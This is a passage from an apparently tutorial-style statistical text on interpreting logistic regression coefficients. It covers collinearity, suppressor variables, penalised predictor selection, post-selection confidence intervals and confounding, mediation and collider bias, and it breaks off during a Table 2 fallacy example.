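Ordinary linear regression weights all patients equally, but logistic regression weights each patient by p(1 − p), where p is the patient's predicted risk. This weight is 0.25 at 50% risk and about 0.02 at 2% risk, so one patient at 50% risk counts as much as about 13 patients at 2% risk. How well the model can separate the coefficients of two correlated predictors therefore depends mainly on their correlation among patients with high weights. If two markers rise together in healthy people but diverge in the very ill, a logistic model may separate their coefficients better than the overall correlation suggests. If they diverge only in people at very low risk, it will separate them less well.

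*Multicollinearity diagnosis in generalized linear models* (García-García, Bazán Guzmán and Salmerón-Gómez, 2026) reviews the theory of how a model's weights affect collinearity. When the weights are fairly equal, collinearity is about the same as in a linear model with the same predictors. Very unequal weights can make it much worse, even for predictors that are uncorrelated before weighting, and occasionally make it milder. The review recalculates a well-known example with 27 cancer patients, 9 of whom had a complete remission. The condition number, which measures collinearity across the whole model, including the intercept, and equals 1 when there is none, is 191 without the weights and 315 with them.

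Weights also determine how much information a sample contains. At 10% risk, a patient's weight is 0.09, so 500 such patients provide about as much information as 180 patients at 50% risk.

### When chance decides the sign

Suppose researchers fit the two-marker model to 500 patients with an average risk of 10%. The markers have a correlation of 0.95, and both true coefficients are 0.3. If every patient has a weight of 0.09, nw is 45, and the variance of each estimated coefficient is 10.3/45, or about 0.23. The standard error is then about 0.48, which is larger than either true coefficient.

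If the estimates follow a normal distribution around the true value, each has about a 26% chance of being negative. Both are almost never negative at once, because their sum is 0.6 with a standard error of only 0.15. So in just over half of such samples, exactly one of two equally harmful markers would appear protective. If the markers were uncorrelated, each coefficient would have a standard error of 0.15 and about a 2% chance of having the wrong sign.

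This calculation is approximate because it treats the patients' risks, and therefore their weights, as equal. With coefficients this small, allowing for the variation in risk would raise the standard errors by only one or two per cent. The normal distribution is also an approximation, since the sample contains only about 50 events.

More patients would solve this problem. About 5,100 would give each coefficient the same precision as 500 would if the markers were uncorrelated. With 50,000, the standard error would fall to 0.05 and a wrong sign would be very unlikely, though the VIF would still be 10.3. *Overcoming the inconsistences of the variance inflation factor* (2020) makes the same point about linear regression, where a VIF above 10, a common warning threshold, need not mean a large variance if the sample is large or the noise is small.

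Sharma and colleagues show how unstable coefficients can be in real data. They used linear regression to predict the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting from 81 predictors that summarise its chemical composition. Many of these predictors are near-duplicates, such as different kinds of average of the same quantity. They refitted the model to 500 bootstrap samples, each of 810 materials drawn at random with replacement. The coefficients often varied between samples by at least their average size. One of the largest coefficients belonged to a predictor with a VIF of about 10,000, which the other predictors could reproduce almost perfectly.

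Collinearity also causes problems for the associational reading. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, object that holding the other predictors constant is unrealistic when predictors change together. In the two-marker example, the first marker has a standard deviation of only 0.31 among patients with the same value of the second. If the markers are normally distributed, a sample of 500 will probably contain no more than one or two patients whose first marker is at least one unit from the value predicted by their second. The coefficient for one unit of the first marker therefore describes a comparison that the data hardly contain, so it depends on the model's straight-line assumption.

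### Accurate predictions from unreliable coefficients

Suppose the researchers' sample gives coefficients of 0.8 and −0.2 instead of 0.3 and 0.3, errors of a typical size for this example. The coefficients still sum to 0.6, so the predicted log-odds are right for any patient whose two markers are equal. For other patients, the error is half the difference between the markers, 0.5 × (x₁ − x₂), which is usually small at a correlation of 0.95.

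Fitting only weakly constrains the difference between the coefficients of two correlated predictors. Sharma and colleagues call this difference a "soft mode", a direction in which the coefficients can change a lot with little loss of accuracy. At r = 0.95, an error in the difference between the coefficients reduces accuracy by 1/39 as much as an equal error in their sum.

This tolerance disappears if the model is used at a hospital where the markers are less closely related, perhaps because many patients take a drug that lowers only one of them. The table shows results for the same wrong coefficients at three levels of correlation. Its last column gives the predictions for patients whose true risk is 10% and whose markers differ, in either direction, by one standard deviation of the gap between them.

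| Correlation in the new hospital | Standard deviation of the gap | Error in the log-odds | Predicted risk when the true risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 8.7% or 11.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 6.3% or 15.5% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 5.2% or 18.4% |

Testing the model on new patients from the original hospital would not reveal this weakness, because their markers are correlated just as they were in the original sample. Refitting a model elsewhere can also change its coefficients. In *Development and temporal prospective validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of depressive symptoms in people with chronic lung disease, the coefficient for quality of life changed sign in a later cohort whose predictors were more strongly correlated.

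Ridge regression is a common remedy. It penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which mostly shrinks the poorly estimated difference between the coefficients and leaves their sum nearly intact. In linear regression with two standardised predictors and r = 0.95, a penalty of 0.1, the value that Sharma and colleagues found suitable for their data, would turn coefficients of 0.8 and −0.2 into 0.45 and 0.12. Both signs are now correct, but the same penalty would turn 0.6 and 0 into 0.39 and 0.19, even if those were the true values and the second predictor added nothing. The stability of ridge regression comes from the assumption that correlated predictors have similar coefficients. Sharma and colleagues warn that the pattern of coefficients can change drastically with the strength of the penalty while the predictions barely change, so we cannot use the quality of the predictions to decide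 which pattern to believe.

### Suppressor variables

Sharma and colleagues also fitted their superconductor model to much larger samples of 16,200 materials. The coefficients became far more stable, and the model predicted new data almost as well as the data used to fit it. Yet some nearly duplicate predictors still had coefficients with opposite signs. For instance, the ordinary and geometric means of a compound's atomic masses are strongly correlated with each other, and both correlate with the outcome in the same direction. Sampling error cannot explain why their coefficients had opposite signs.

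The simplest explanation for such a pattern is that one predictor can cancel noise in another. Imagine two measurements:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The outcome depends only on the signal, which equals x₁ − x₂. If the log-odds rise by b for each unit of signal, the best coefficients are therefore b for x₁ and −b for x₂. By itself, x₂ has no association with the outcome, but it gets a non-zero coefficient because it removes noise from x₁. Such a predictor is called a suppressor variable. A larger sample only makes the estimate of −b more precise.

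In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers against the common practice of taking a large coefficient as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task. In their example, one sensor records brain activity mixed with the heartbeat, and another records the heartbeat alone. The two coefficients are equally large, though only the first sensor records the activity of interest. They add that, in an extreme case, a surgeon who relied on such coefficients could cut in the wrong place.

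*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a clinical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so the same reading can be high for a young person and ordinary for an older one. A model that predicts the disease will use age to correct for this.

With invented numbers, let normal systolic pressure be 90 mmHg plus half the patient's age, and let the log-odds of the disease rise by 0.04 for each mmHg above normal. The formula is then

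log-odds = constant + 0.04 × pressure − 0.02 × age

At a pressure of 130, a man of 40 is 20 mmHg above normal and a man of 80 is at normal, so the younger man's log-odds are higher by 0.8. The negative age coefficient is correct and necessary, but the disease is equally common at every age, so the minus sign does not mean that older people get it less often.

The VIF does not detect this. If the standard deviation is 10 years for age and 15 mmHg for patients' deviations from normal pressure, the correlation between age and pressure is 0.32 and the VIF is 1.11. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) similarly reports suppression at a VIF of 1.10, and explains in its appendix that the VIF depends only on how the predictors relate to each other, not on how each relates to the outcome.

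Real predictors are rarely as clear-cut as x₁ and x₂. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, show what happens in between. In linear regression with two standardised predictors, the coefficient of the second is

b₂ = (r₂ − r₁ × r₁₂)/(1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the predictors' correlations with the outcome, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. In the examples, r₁ is 0.44, r₁₂ is 0.60, and only r₂ varies.

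| Second predictor's correlation with the outcome | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 | Redundancy |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | −0.26 | Negative suppression |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.41 | Classical suppression |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −0.73 | Reciprocal suppression |

Redundancy is the most common case, in which both coefficients shrink because the predictors share information. Only negative suppression reverses a sign, giving the second predictor a negative coefficient even though it is positively correlated with the outcome. This happens when r₂ falls below r₁ × r₁₂, which is 0.26 in these examples. If the two predictors are near-duplicates, a very small difference in their correlations with the outcome is enough to reverse the sign. At r₁₂ = 0.95, correlations of 0.50 and 0.45 with the outcome produce coefficients of 0.74 and −0.26. The same effect may explain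 the opposite signs in the superconductor model.

Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) discuss a well-known medical case in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*. Adults who were heavier at birth have slightly lower blood pressure. They also tend to weigh more as adults, and heavier adults tend to have higher blood pressure. By the formula, adding current weight to the model must make the coefficient for birth weight more negative, as in the last row of the table. The adjusted coefficient can therefore look like strong evidence about birth weight, even though the unadjusted association is weak.

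### From coefficients to associations

Haufe and colleagues' first paper also proposed a correction. They call a model that calculates the outcome from the measurements a backward model. A forward model works in the opposite direction and describes each measurement as a multiple of the signal plus a remainder. If the model's log-odds, measured from their average, serve as the estimate of the signal, the forward model for predictor j is

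xⱼ = aⱼ × log-odds + remainder

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the log-odds. To find aⱼ, take the covariance of both sides with the log-odds. The remainder drops out, leaving

Cov(xⱼ, log-odds) = aⱼ × Var(log-odds)

The log-odds are a sum of predictors multiplied by their coefficients. Their covariance with xⱼ is therefore the sum of xⱼ's covariances with all the predictors, each multiplied by that predictor's coefficient. If Σ is the predictors' covariance matrix and b is the list of coefficients, the result for all predictors at once is

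a = Σb / Var(log-odds)

In the blood-pressure example, pressure has a variance of 250, age has a variance of 100, and their covariance is 50. The correction gives

pressure: 250 × 0.04 + 50 × (−0.02) = 9

age: 50 × 0.04 + 100 × (−0.02) = 0

The variance of the log-odds is 0.36, so the corrected value for pressure is 9/0.36, or 25. Patients whose predicted log-odds are higher by 1 have, on average, a blood pressure 25 mmHg higher, but their average age is the same.

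The correction also works when the suppressor has the larger coefficient. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, one measurement has a correlation of 0.83 with the outcome, and the other, the suppressor, has a correlation of only 0.04. The best combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome and gives the suppressor twice the coefficient of the first measurement. The correction gives the suppressor a value of zero.

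In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) later derived general results for an informative predictor and a suppressor with correlated noise. The suppressor's coefficient equals the informative predictor's coefficient multiplied by −c × s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations in the two predictors. Expressing the suppressor in larger units, such as metres instead of millimetres, shrinks s₂ and can make the coefficient arbitrarily large. They proved that the covariance correction gives the suppressor exactly zero, whereas SHAP, LIME and several other popular explanation methods do not. Most of the methods that give the suppressor zero account for correlations between predictors in the data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*,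 an earlier benchmark study, uses the same kind of signal and noise.

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines methods for removing correlations before fitting the model. It finds that the suppressor can still get a non-zero coefficient, since the transformed predictors are mixtures of the original ones.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the correction to non-linear models by applying it to a linear approximation around one patient. They relate the predictors to the model's output instead of the true outcome, because using the true outcome would explain the task rather than the model. This choice matters for penalised models. If a penalty shrank the age coefficient to −0.01 and left the pressure coefficient at 0.04, the calculation for age would give 1 instead of 0. That result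 would accurately describe the new model, whose predictions would rise with age.

For the two inflammation markers, the correction fixes the wrong sign. Before division by the variance, it turns the unlucky estimates of 0.8 and −0.2 into 0.61 and 0.56, close to the 0.585 that both markers would get from their true coefficients. But true coefficients of 0.6 and 0 would become 0.60 and 0.57, so a marker that added nothing to the prediction would look almost as important as the only one that contributed. The corrected values show which predictors vary with the predicted risk, but they cannot separate the contributions of predictors that vary together. They aren't causal effects either, as *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) points out when it applies the method to bone scans.

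Wilming and colleagues add that real suppressors usually have some association with the outcome, in which case their correct importance is unclear. Readers of a published model also face a practical obstacle, because they need the covariances of the predictors as well as the coefficients.

### Whether the suppressor's coefficient is wrong

A defender of transparent models can reply that the age coefficient of −0.02 needs no correction, because it describes what the formula does. If a clerk types 45 instead of 75, the predicted odds rise by 82%, and someone checking the system for such errors needs to know this. The corrected value of zero would suggest that age could be mistyped or left out without changing the prediction. This reply relies on the model reading, as does Rudin's argument that a simple model is its own explanation.

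Haufe and colleagues (2026) start from a different requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance only to predictors associated with the outcome. They argue that people assume this property when they use explanations to check a model against medical knowledge, discover risk factors or choose treatments. For example, a doctor who sees age marked as important will probably think the disease is related to age.

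Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a predictor. In the blood-pressure example, ten more years of age lower the log-odds by 0.2, but the normal rise in pressure over those years raises them by 0.2. The formula includes age to cancel the effect of that rise, so predicted risk is unrelated to age. The defender has in mind changing the age on the form while leaving the pressure alone, whereas Haufe and colleagues are comparing real patients of different ages.

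The associational reading falls between these positions. Among patients with the same blood pressure, older ones have the disease less often, so the coefficient is correct as a comparison of matched patients. Haufe and colleagues instead require a property of the unadjusted association, in which patients of different ages also differ in blood pressure. A suppressor's coefficient can therefore be correct under both the model and associational readings, and mislead only a reader who forgets the matching or takes the coefficient as causal.

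The coefficient table is not a sufficient explanation for a doctor, even though the age coefficient is not an error. If age and pressure were uncorrelated, the same coefficients, 0.04 for pressure and −0.02 for age, would mean that older patients had the disease less often overall. The table does not show whether the two are correlated. A short model is easier to check, but Haufe and colleagues note that a sparse model may still include suppressors.

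## How choosing a few predictors changes the coefficients that remain

A predictor's coefficient depends on which other predictors are in the model, and developers often leave that choice to an algorithm. The blood-clot model that Arnold and colleagues discuss began with 20 candidates. The lasso and a backward selection procedure cut them to two, tumour site and D-dimer. The published formula omits the other 18, which is equivalent to setting their coefficients to zero. To interpret any of the 20 coefficients, including the zeros, a reader needs to know how the algorithm chose.

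### What each method minimises

The methods all measure fit with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each patient's actual outcome, averaged over all n patients. Maximum likelihood minimises the loss alone. The other methods in the table add a penalty for complexity. The developer sets the penalty strengths, λ and C.

| Method | Quantity it minimises |
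|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | loss |
| Best subset by AIC | loss + (number of predictors)/n |
| Lasso | loss + λ × (sum of absolute coefficients) |
| Ridge | loss + λ × ½ × (sum of squared coefficients) |
| Elastic net | loss + λ × (a weighted mix of the lasso and ridge penalties) |
| RiskSLIM | loss + C × (number of non-zero coefficients), using small whole numbers only |

Stepwise selection is missing from the table because, in its usual form, it does not minimise any overall quantity. Backward elimination starts with all candidates, removes the one with the largest p-value, refits the model and repeats until every remaining p-value is below a threshold. Forward selection starts with none and adds the most significant candidate each time. Some developers use AIC, the Akaike information criterion, instead of p-values. Heinze, Wallisch and Dunkler (2018), in *Variable selection*, note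 that when two models differ by one predictor, choosing the lower AIC amounts to using a p-value threshold of 0.157. Even with AIC, a stepwise search follows only one path through the possible models, whereas a full search over 20 candidates would compare more than a million.

In a linear regression with uncorrelated, standardised predictors, the lasso penalty moves each unpenalised coefficient towards zero by λ and stops at zero, while the ridge penalty divides each one by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.1, the lasso turns coefficients of 0.50 and 0.08 into 0.40 and 0, while ridge turns them into 0.45 and 0.07. Ridge therefore keeps every predictor. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) extends the same steps to logistic regression by solving a series of weighted linear problems. Developers usually choose λ by cross-validation,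 which fits the model to part of the data, tests its predictions on the rest and keeps the λ that predicts best.

### Why a zero does not mean "irrelevant"

Suppose two inflammation markers, A and B, are nearly identical, so that only the sum of their coefficients matters much for prediction, and the best sum is 0.6. The table shows the size of each kind of penalty for three ways of dividing this sum between A and B.

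| Coefficients of A and B | Sum of absolute values (lasso) | Sum of squares (ridge) | Non-zero coefficients (AIC, RiskSLIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 0.8 and −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2 |

The lasso penalty discourages opposite signs, which improves on maximum likelihood when the true coefficients are both positive. But the penalty is the same for coefficients of 0.6 and 0 as for 0.3 and 0.3, so chance variation in the sample determines which pair the model ends up with. The ridge penalty is smaller for the even split. A penalty on the number of predictors is smaller when one marker is dropped, and chance variation again determines which one.

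A small chance difference between two highly correlated markers can make the lasso drop one of them. Suppose markers A and B have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome. In a linear regression with λ = 0.1, the lasso gives each a coefficient of 0.21. If B's correlation with the outcome were 0.48 instead, the lasso would give A 0.40 and B zero, while ridge would give them 0.31 and 0.17. In samples of 100 patients, chance produces a gap of at least 0.02 between the two correlations with the outcome nearly half the time, even if the markers are equally informative in the population.

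Friedman and colleagues point out that with k identical predictors, ridge gives each one 1/k of the coefficient that a single copy would get alone, whereas the lasso solution is no longer unique. Adding even a small ridge penalty to the lasso, as the elastic net does, makes the solution unique. The elastic net can still set some coefficients to zero, but it pulls the coefficients of correlated predictors towards each other.

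A model may lose very little accuracy when a coefficient is wrongly set to zero. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* simulated seven predictors, all with non-zero true coefficients, four of them correlated with one another at 0.8. The lasso could select a random subset of those four. With three events per predictor, its median C-statistic, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 0.868, compared with 0.872 for ridge and 0.862 for maximum likelihood. These scores alone would give a developer little reason to suspect that the lasso's zeros were wrong.

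### Whole-number scores and time limits

RiskSLIM penalises the number of predictors, not the size of their coefficients, so the penalty does not shrink the coefficients that remain. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, describe the penalty parameter C as the largest loss of fit allowed for removing a predictor. Developers can also add rules, such as a limit of five predictors or a ban on including both of two alternatives. A predictor's coefficient can therefore be zero because of a rule about the length of the score.

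Rounding a lasso model's coefficients is simpler, but Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) point out in *FasterRisk* that this adds rounding error to the error from shrinkage. Their method first finds sparse models without the lasso penalty, then tries many multipliers for the coefficients before rounding them. It produces several scores of similar accuracy. Two of its scores for breast cancer, built from the same mammogram data, have AUCs (another name for the C-statistic) of 0.853 and 0.859 on new patients. An oval mass subtracts two points in one score but has no effect in the other, which instead adds a point for being 45 or older.

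Finding the best whole-number score can take hours. On artificial data with 20 predictors and 50,000 records, Ustun and Rudin's algorithm found a good score after 9 minutes but took 234 minutes to find the best one. A developer who stopped it after an hour would have got different points. Grzeszczyk and colleagues, whose 2024 method MISS extends RiskSLIM to more than two outcomes, warn that coefficients may vary "between executions on different CPUs or timeouts". A faster processor can search further before the time limit, so the same data and settings can produce different scores on two computers.

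These programs report an optimality gap, which compares the best score found with a bound that no permitted score can beat. A gap of zero proves that no permitted score is better. When Grzeszczyk and colleagues tested RiskSLIM on a breast cancer dataset, it reached its 20-minute limit with a gap of 1.0, the largest possible. The resulting score still predicted very well, with an AUC of 0.98, but its points were not proven to be the best available. Even a gap of zero applies only to one dataset and one objective. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) optimises the usefulness of the resulting decisions instead of the loss, which could produce different points from the same patients.

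### Why the penalty needs a common scale

Changing a predictor's unit does not affect the predictions of an unpenalised model, but it changes the penalty in a lasso model. For creatinine, the penalty would be almost 90 times larger for a coefficient per mg/dL than for the equivalent coefficient per µmol/L, so the laboratory's unit could determine whether creatinine stayed in the model. Developers therefore standardise the predictors before fitting. According to Heinze and colleagues, lasso software often does this internally and then converts the coefficients back, so users may not notice.

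Standardising removes the problem of units but creates another for yes/no predictors. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, study linear regression with uncorrelated predictors. If a share q of patients has a condition and its true coefficient is b (a positive number), the lasso coefficient without sampling noise is

b − λ/√(q(1 − q))

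or zero if this is negative. For b = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, a condition that affects half of the patients gets a coefficient of 0.30, one that affects 10% gets 0.17, and one that affects 2% gets zero. The rare condition matters just as much to a patient who has it. Dividing yes/no predictors by their variance instead of their standard deviation would treat all three conditions alike, but the estimates would be noisier.

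The lasso can select entirely different predictors when they are scaled another way. In one of Larsson and Wallin's datasets, the five predictors with the largest lasso coefficients after standardising all had coefficients of zero when each predictor was scaled by its maximum value instead.

### Shrinkage and exaggeration

The lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, as when 0.50 became 0.40. This shrinkage is deliberate because smaller coefficients vary less between samples and often predict better. But it makes the associational reading harder because the coefficient understates the difference between patients by an amount that depends on λ. The adaptive lasso reduces this bias by penalising apparently strong predictors less. Another option is to refit the model with only the selected predictors and no penalty.

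Selecting predictors by significance has the opposite effect on the coefficients that remain. Suppose a predictor is uncorrelated with the others and its estimated coefficient has a standard error of 0.15. Backward elimination with a p-value threshold of 0.05 keeps the predictor only if the estimate has an absolute value of at least 0.29. The results below assume that the estimates are normally distributed.

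| True coefficient | Samples that keep the predictor | Average estimate when kept | 95% intervals that contain the truth when kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.35 in either direction | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.33 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 0.38 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 76% | 0.46 | 97% |

When a predictor's true coefficient is 0.2, its estimate averages nearly 0.4 in the samples where selection keeps the predictor, because selection keeps it only when the sample overestimates the coefficient. If we count the estimate as zero whenever the predictor is dropped, the average over all samples is only 0.10. Selection therefore makes the estimate too small on average but too large in the models that include the predictor. It biases the coefficients of strong predictors much less, because it keeps them in most samples.

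A looser threshold reduces the exaggeration. At 0.157, the equivalent of AIC, 47% of samples would keep the predictor with a true coefficient of 0.2, and its average estimate in those samples would be 0.32. Heinze and colleagues advise against a threshold stricter than 0.157 when there are fewer than 25 events per candidate predictor. They stress that the count must include every candidate, though many researchers count only the predictors in the final model. The count for the clot model is therefore 20, although only two predictors remain in the final model.

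The last column of the table shows why ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow after selection. Their formula assumes the predictors were fixed in advance, so it does not account for samples in which the predictor would have been removed. When the true coefficient is zero, the reported interval never contains zero, because the predictor is kept only if its interval excludes zero.

### What the remaining coefficients absorb

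When a predictor drops out, the ones that stay take over part of its association with the outcome. In the invented admission model, heart failure has a coefficient of 0.80 and each regular medicine has one of 0.10. Suppose that, among patients of the same age, each additional medicine goes with a probability of heart failure that is 3 percentage points higher. Without heart failure in the model, the medicines coefficient becomes roughly

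0.10 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.12

The new coefficient compares patients of the same age who differ by one medicine and also, on average, in how likely they are to have heart failure. It is correct for that comparison, but the original coefficient also held heart failure fixed.

The change can be much larger. Heinze and colleagues used linear regression to predict body fat percentage from three strongly correlated measurements. The table gives the coefficient for weight in four models and the share of variation each model explains (adjusted R²).

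| Predictors in the model | Coefficient for weight, per kg | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.42 | 38% |
| Weight and height | 0.58 | 54% |
| Weight and abdomen circumference | −0.29 | 72% |
| Weight, height and abdomen circumference | −0.22 | 72% |

Heavier people have more body fat, but among people with the same abdomen circumference, heavier ones have less, perhaps because more of their weight is muscle. An algorithm that dropped abdomen circumference would reverse the sign of the weight coefficient. Dropping height from the largest model would barely affect the fit but would change the weight coefficient by about a third.

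### Confidence intervals designed for selected models

Any interval for the medicines coefficient needs a target, the value it is meant to cover, which could be 0.10 or 0.12. Kammer, Dunkler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research*, call these the full-model view and the submodel view. The full-model target is the coefficient when every candidate predictor is included. The submodel target is the coefficient when only the selected predictors are included, and using it does not require assuming that the selected model is true.

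| Method | Target | What it assumes or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sample splitting | Submodel | Enough patients to select predictors in one part of the data and estimate coefficients in the other |
| Exact selective inference | Submodel | A lasso penalty fixed in advance; for linear regression, also a separate estimate of the noise |
| PoSI (universally valid post-selection inference) | Submodel | A continuous outcome; works after any selection method |
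| Debiased lasso | Full model | A correct full model in which few coefficients differ from zero |

Exact selective inference calculates intervals as if the only possible datasets were those that would have led the lasso to the same model. In practice, developers rarely fix the penalty in advance. Kammer and colleagues tested the method with a cross-validated penalty in linear regressions with 17 realistic predictors. Its nominal 90% intervals contained the submodel coefficient 89% of the time in the median scenario, but 26% of the runs gave unstable intervals, some of infinite width. A single weak predictor could make the intervals for all the selected predictors extremely wide. *Alternative Likelihood Approximations for High-Dimensional Intervals for Lasso* (2025) also found intervals orders of magnitude wider than those of other methods in some scenarios.

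PoSI widens every interval enough to cover all the models that the algorithm might have selected, which makes it very cautious. The version that Kammer and colleagues describe also does not apply to logistic regression. The debiased lasso corrects for shrinkage, but *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) points out that debiased intervals often exclude the lasso estimate, so a paper that reported both would often show a coefficient outside its confidence interval.

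Another approach is to repeat the selection in simulated datasets. Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026), in *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection*, applied it to 144 breast cancer patients with 70 candidate genes. The lasso selected four genes in the original data, but selected exactly those four in only 0.6% of the simulated datasets. In their simulations with known coefficients, intervals computed by repeating the selection generally came closer to their stated coverage than intervals that kept the original predictors, though no theory yet guarantees this.

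For a logistic risk model, sample splitting is the easiest of these methods to defend, because it works with any selection procedure and needs only standard software. *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (2026) found that its coverage was close to the intended 90% in most scenarios from about 300 patients. However, splitting makes the coefficient estimates less precise, because they use only part of the data. A study with 50 events would have about 25 for choosing the predictors and 25 for estimating their coefficients, and with so few events the selection would also be less reliable.

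## Why a predictive coefficient is not a causal effect

A very large sample removes most of the sampling error from a coefficient, and choosing the predictors in advance avoids the distortions of predictor selection. Even then, the coefficient may describe an association correctly but have the wrong sign as a causal effect. Fitting a logistic regression does not distinguish a cause of the outcome from a consequence of it or a marker of something else, so a causal reading needs assumptions about which variables affect which others.

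### Causal diagrams

In a causal diagram, each arrow stands for an assumed direct effect. A missing arrow is the stronger assumption, because it rules out such an effect. The table shows three positions a third variable can have relative to a predictor and an outcome.

| Role | Diagram | Example | Result of including it in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | predictor ← confounder → outcome | Severe illness makes doctors more likely to treat and patients more likely to die | Removes a non-causal association |
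| Mediator | predictor → mediator → outcome | Obesity raises blood pressure, which raises the risk of stroke | Removes part of the causal effect |
| Collider | predictor → collider ← outcome | Exercise habits and infection both influence who uses a covid-19 app | Creates a non-causal association |

A confounder and a mediator can produce the same correlations in the data. They differ only in whether the variable affects the predictor or the predictor affects the variable, and telling which usually requires medical knowledge or the order of events.

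### Leaving out a confounder

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors gave a treatment mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 24 of 80 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.43 |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0.47 |
| Everyone | 25 of 100 (25%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 1.52 |

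A logistic model with treatment as its only predictor gives treatment a coefficient of 0.42, an odds ratio of 1.52. Adding severity changes the coefficient to −0.83, an odds ratio of 0.44, which lies between the odds ratios in the first two rows. The treatment appears harmful in the model without severity because 80 of the 100 treated patients were severely ill, compared with 20 of the 100 untreated.

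If severity is the only confounder, the table also shows the treatment's average effect. Treating all 200 patients would give a risk of 17.5%, the average of 30% and 5%, and treating none would give a risk of 30%. The odds ratio for these two risks is 0.49. Confounding therefore accounts for the change from 1.52 to 0.49, and non-collapsibility for the small remaining change to 0.44.

Two hundred patients are too few for precise estimates, but 20,000 patients in the same proportions would give the same two coefficients. The positive coefficient is sensible for prediction. Someone who knows only that a patient received the treatment should expect a higher risk, because treatment is a sign of severe illness.

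### Including a mediator

Now suppose obesity raises systolic blood pressure by 10 mmHg on average, and each mmHg adds 0.04 to the log-odds of a stroke. Obesity also adds 0.3 in ways that do not involve blood pressure. If strokes are rare, the effects add up on the log-odds scale:

total effect = 0.3 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7

A model that includes both predictors gives obesity a coefficient of 0.3. This is the direct effect, which compares obese and other people who have the same blood pressure. The total effect also includes the rise in blood pressure that obesity causes. For someone with a 1% risk of stroke, becoming obese would raise the risk to about 2.0%, whereas the coefficient of 0.3 suggests 1.3%. (When the outcome is common, non-collapsibility also changes the coefficients and the simple sum no longer holds.)

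If a selection algorithm dropped blood pressure, the obesity coefficient would rise to about 0.7, ignoring any shrinkage, and would match the total effect. Dropping severity from the treatment model instead changed a roughly correct coefficient to one with the wrong sign. In both cases, the dropped predictor is correlated with another predictor and with the outcome.

### Adjusting for a collider

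Conditioning on a collider can create an association between two variables that are otherwise unrelated. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses models of covid-19 infection built from phone-app data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exercise has no effect on infection, and that 100 of 1,000 people who exercise a lot are infected, as are 100 of 1,000 who exercise little. Only 10% of the uninfected people who exercise a lot use the app, compared with half of everyone else.

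The app's users then include 50 infected and 90 uninfected people who exercise a lot, a risk of 36%. Among users who exercise little, 50 are infected and 450 are not, a risk of 10%. A model fitted to these users would give exercise an odds ratio of 5. The collider here determines who enters the data but is not a predictor in the model, so a reader could not find it in the coefficient table.

A predictor can also be both a mediator and a collider. OpenSAFELY, a study of over 17 million British adults, found a lower hazard of death from covid-19 among current smokers than among non-smokers, after adjustment for many other factors. These included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so the adjustment may have hidden part of the harm. As van Geloven and colleagues explain, it may also have created a false benefit. Suppose an unmeasured genetic factor causes both respiratory disease and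 death from covid-19. A non-smoker with respiratory disease is then more likely than a smoker with it to carry that factor, which makes smoking look protective. The OpenSAFELY researchers warned against a causal interpretation, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, policy-makers in France nearly excluded smokers from measures to protect high-risk people.

### The Table 2 fallacy

The first table in a medical paper usually describes the patients, and the second often lists adjusted odds ratios for every predictor. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the error of interpreting all the entries in the second table as the same kind of effect.

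Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke. In their diagram, age affects smoking, HIV and stroke, smoking affects HIV and stroke, and HIV affects stroke. The model is

log-odds of stroke = b₀ + b₁ × HIV + b₂ × smoking + b₃ × age

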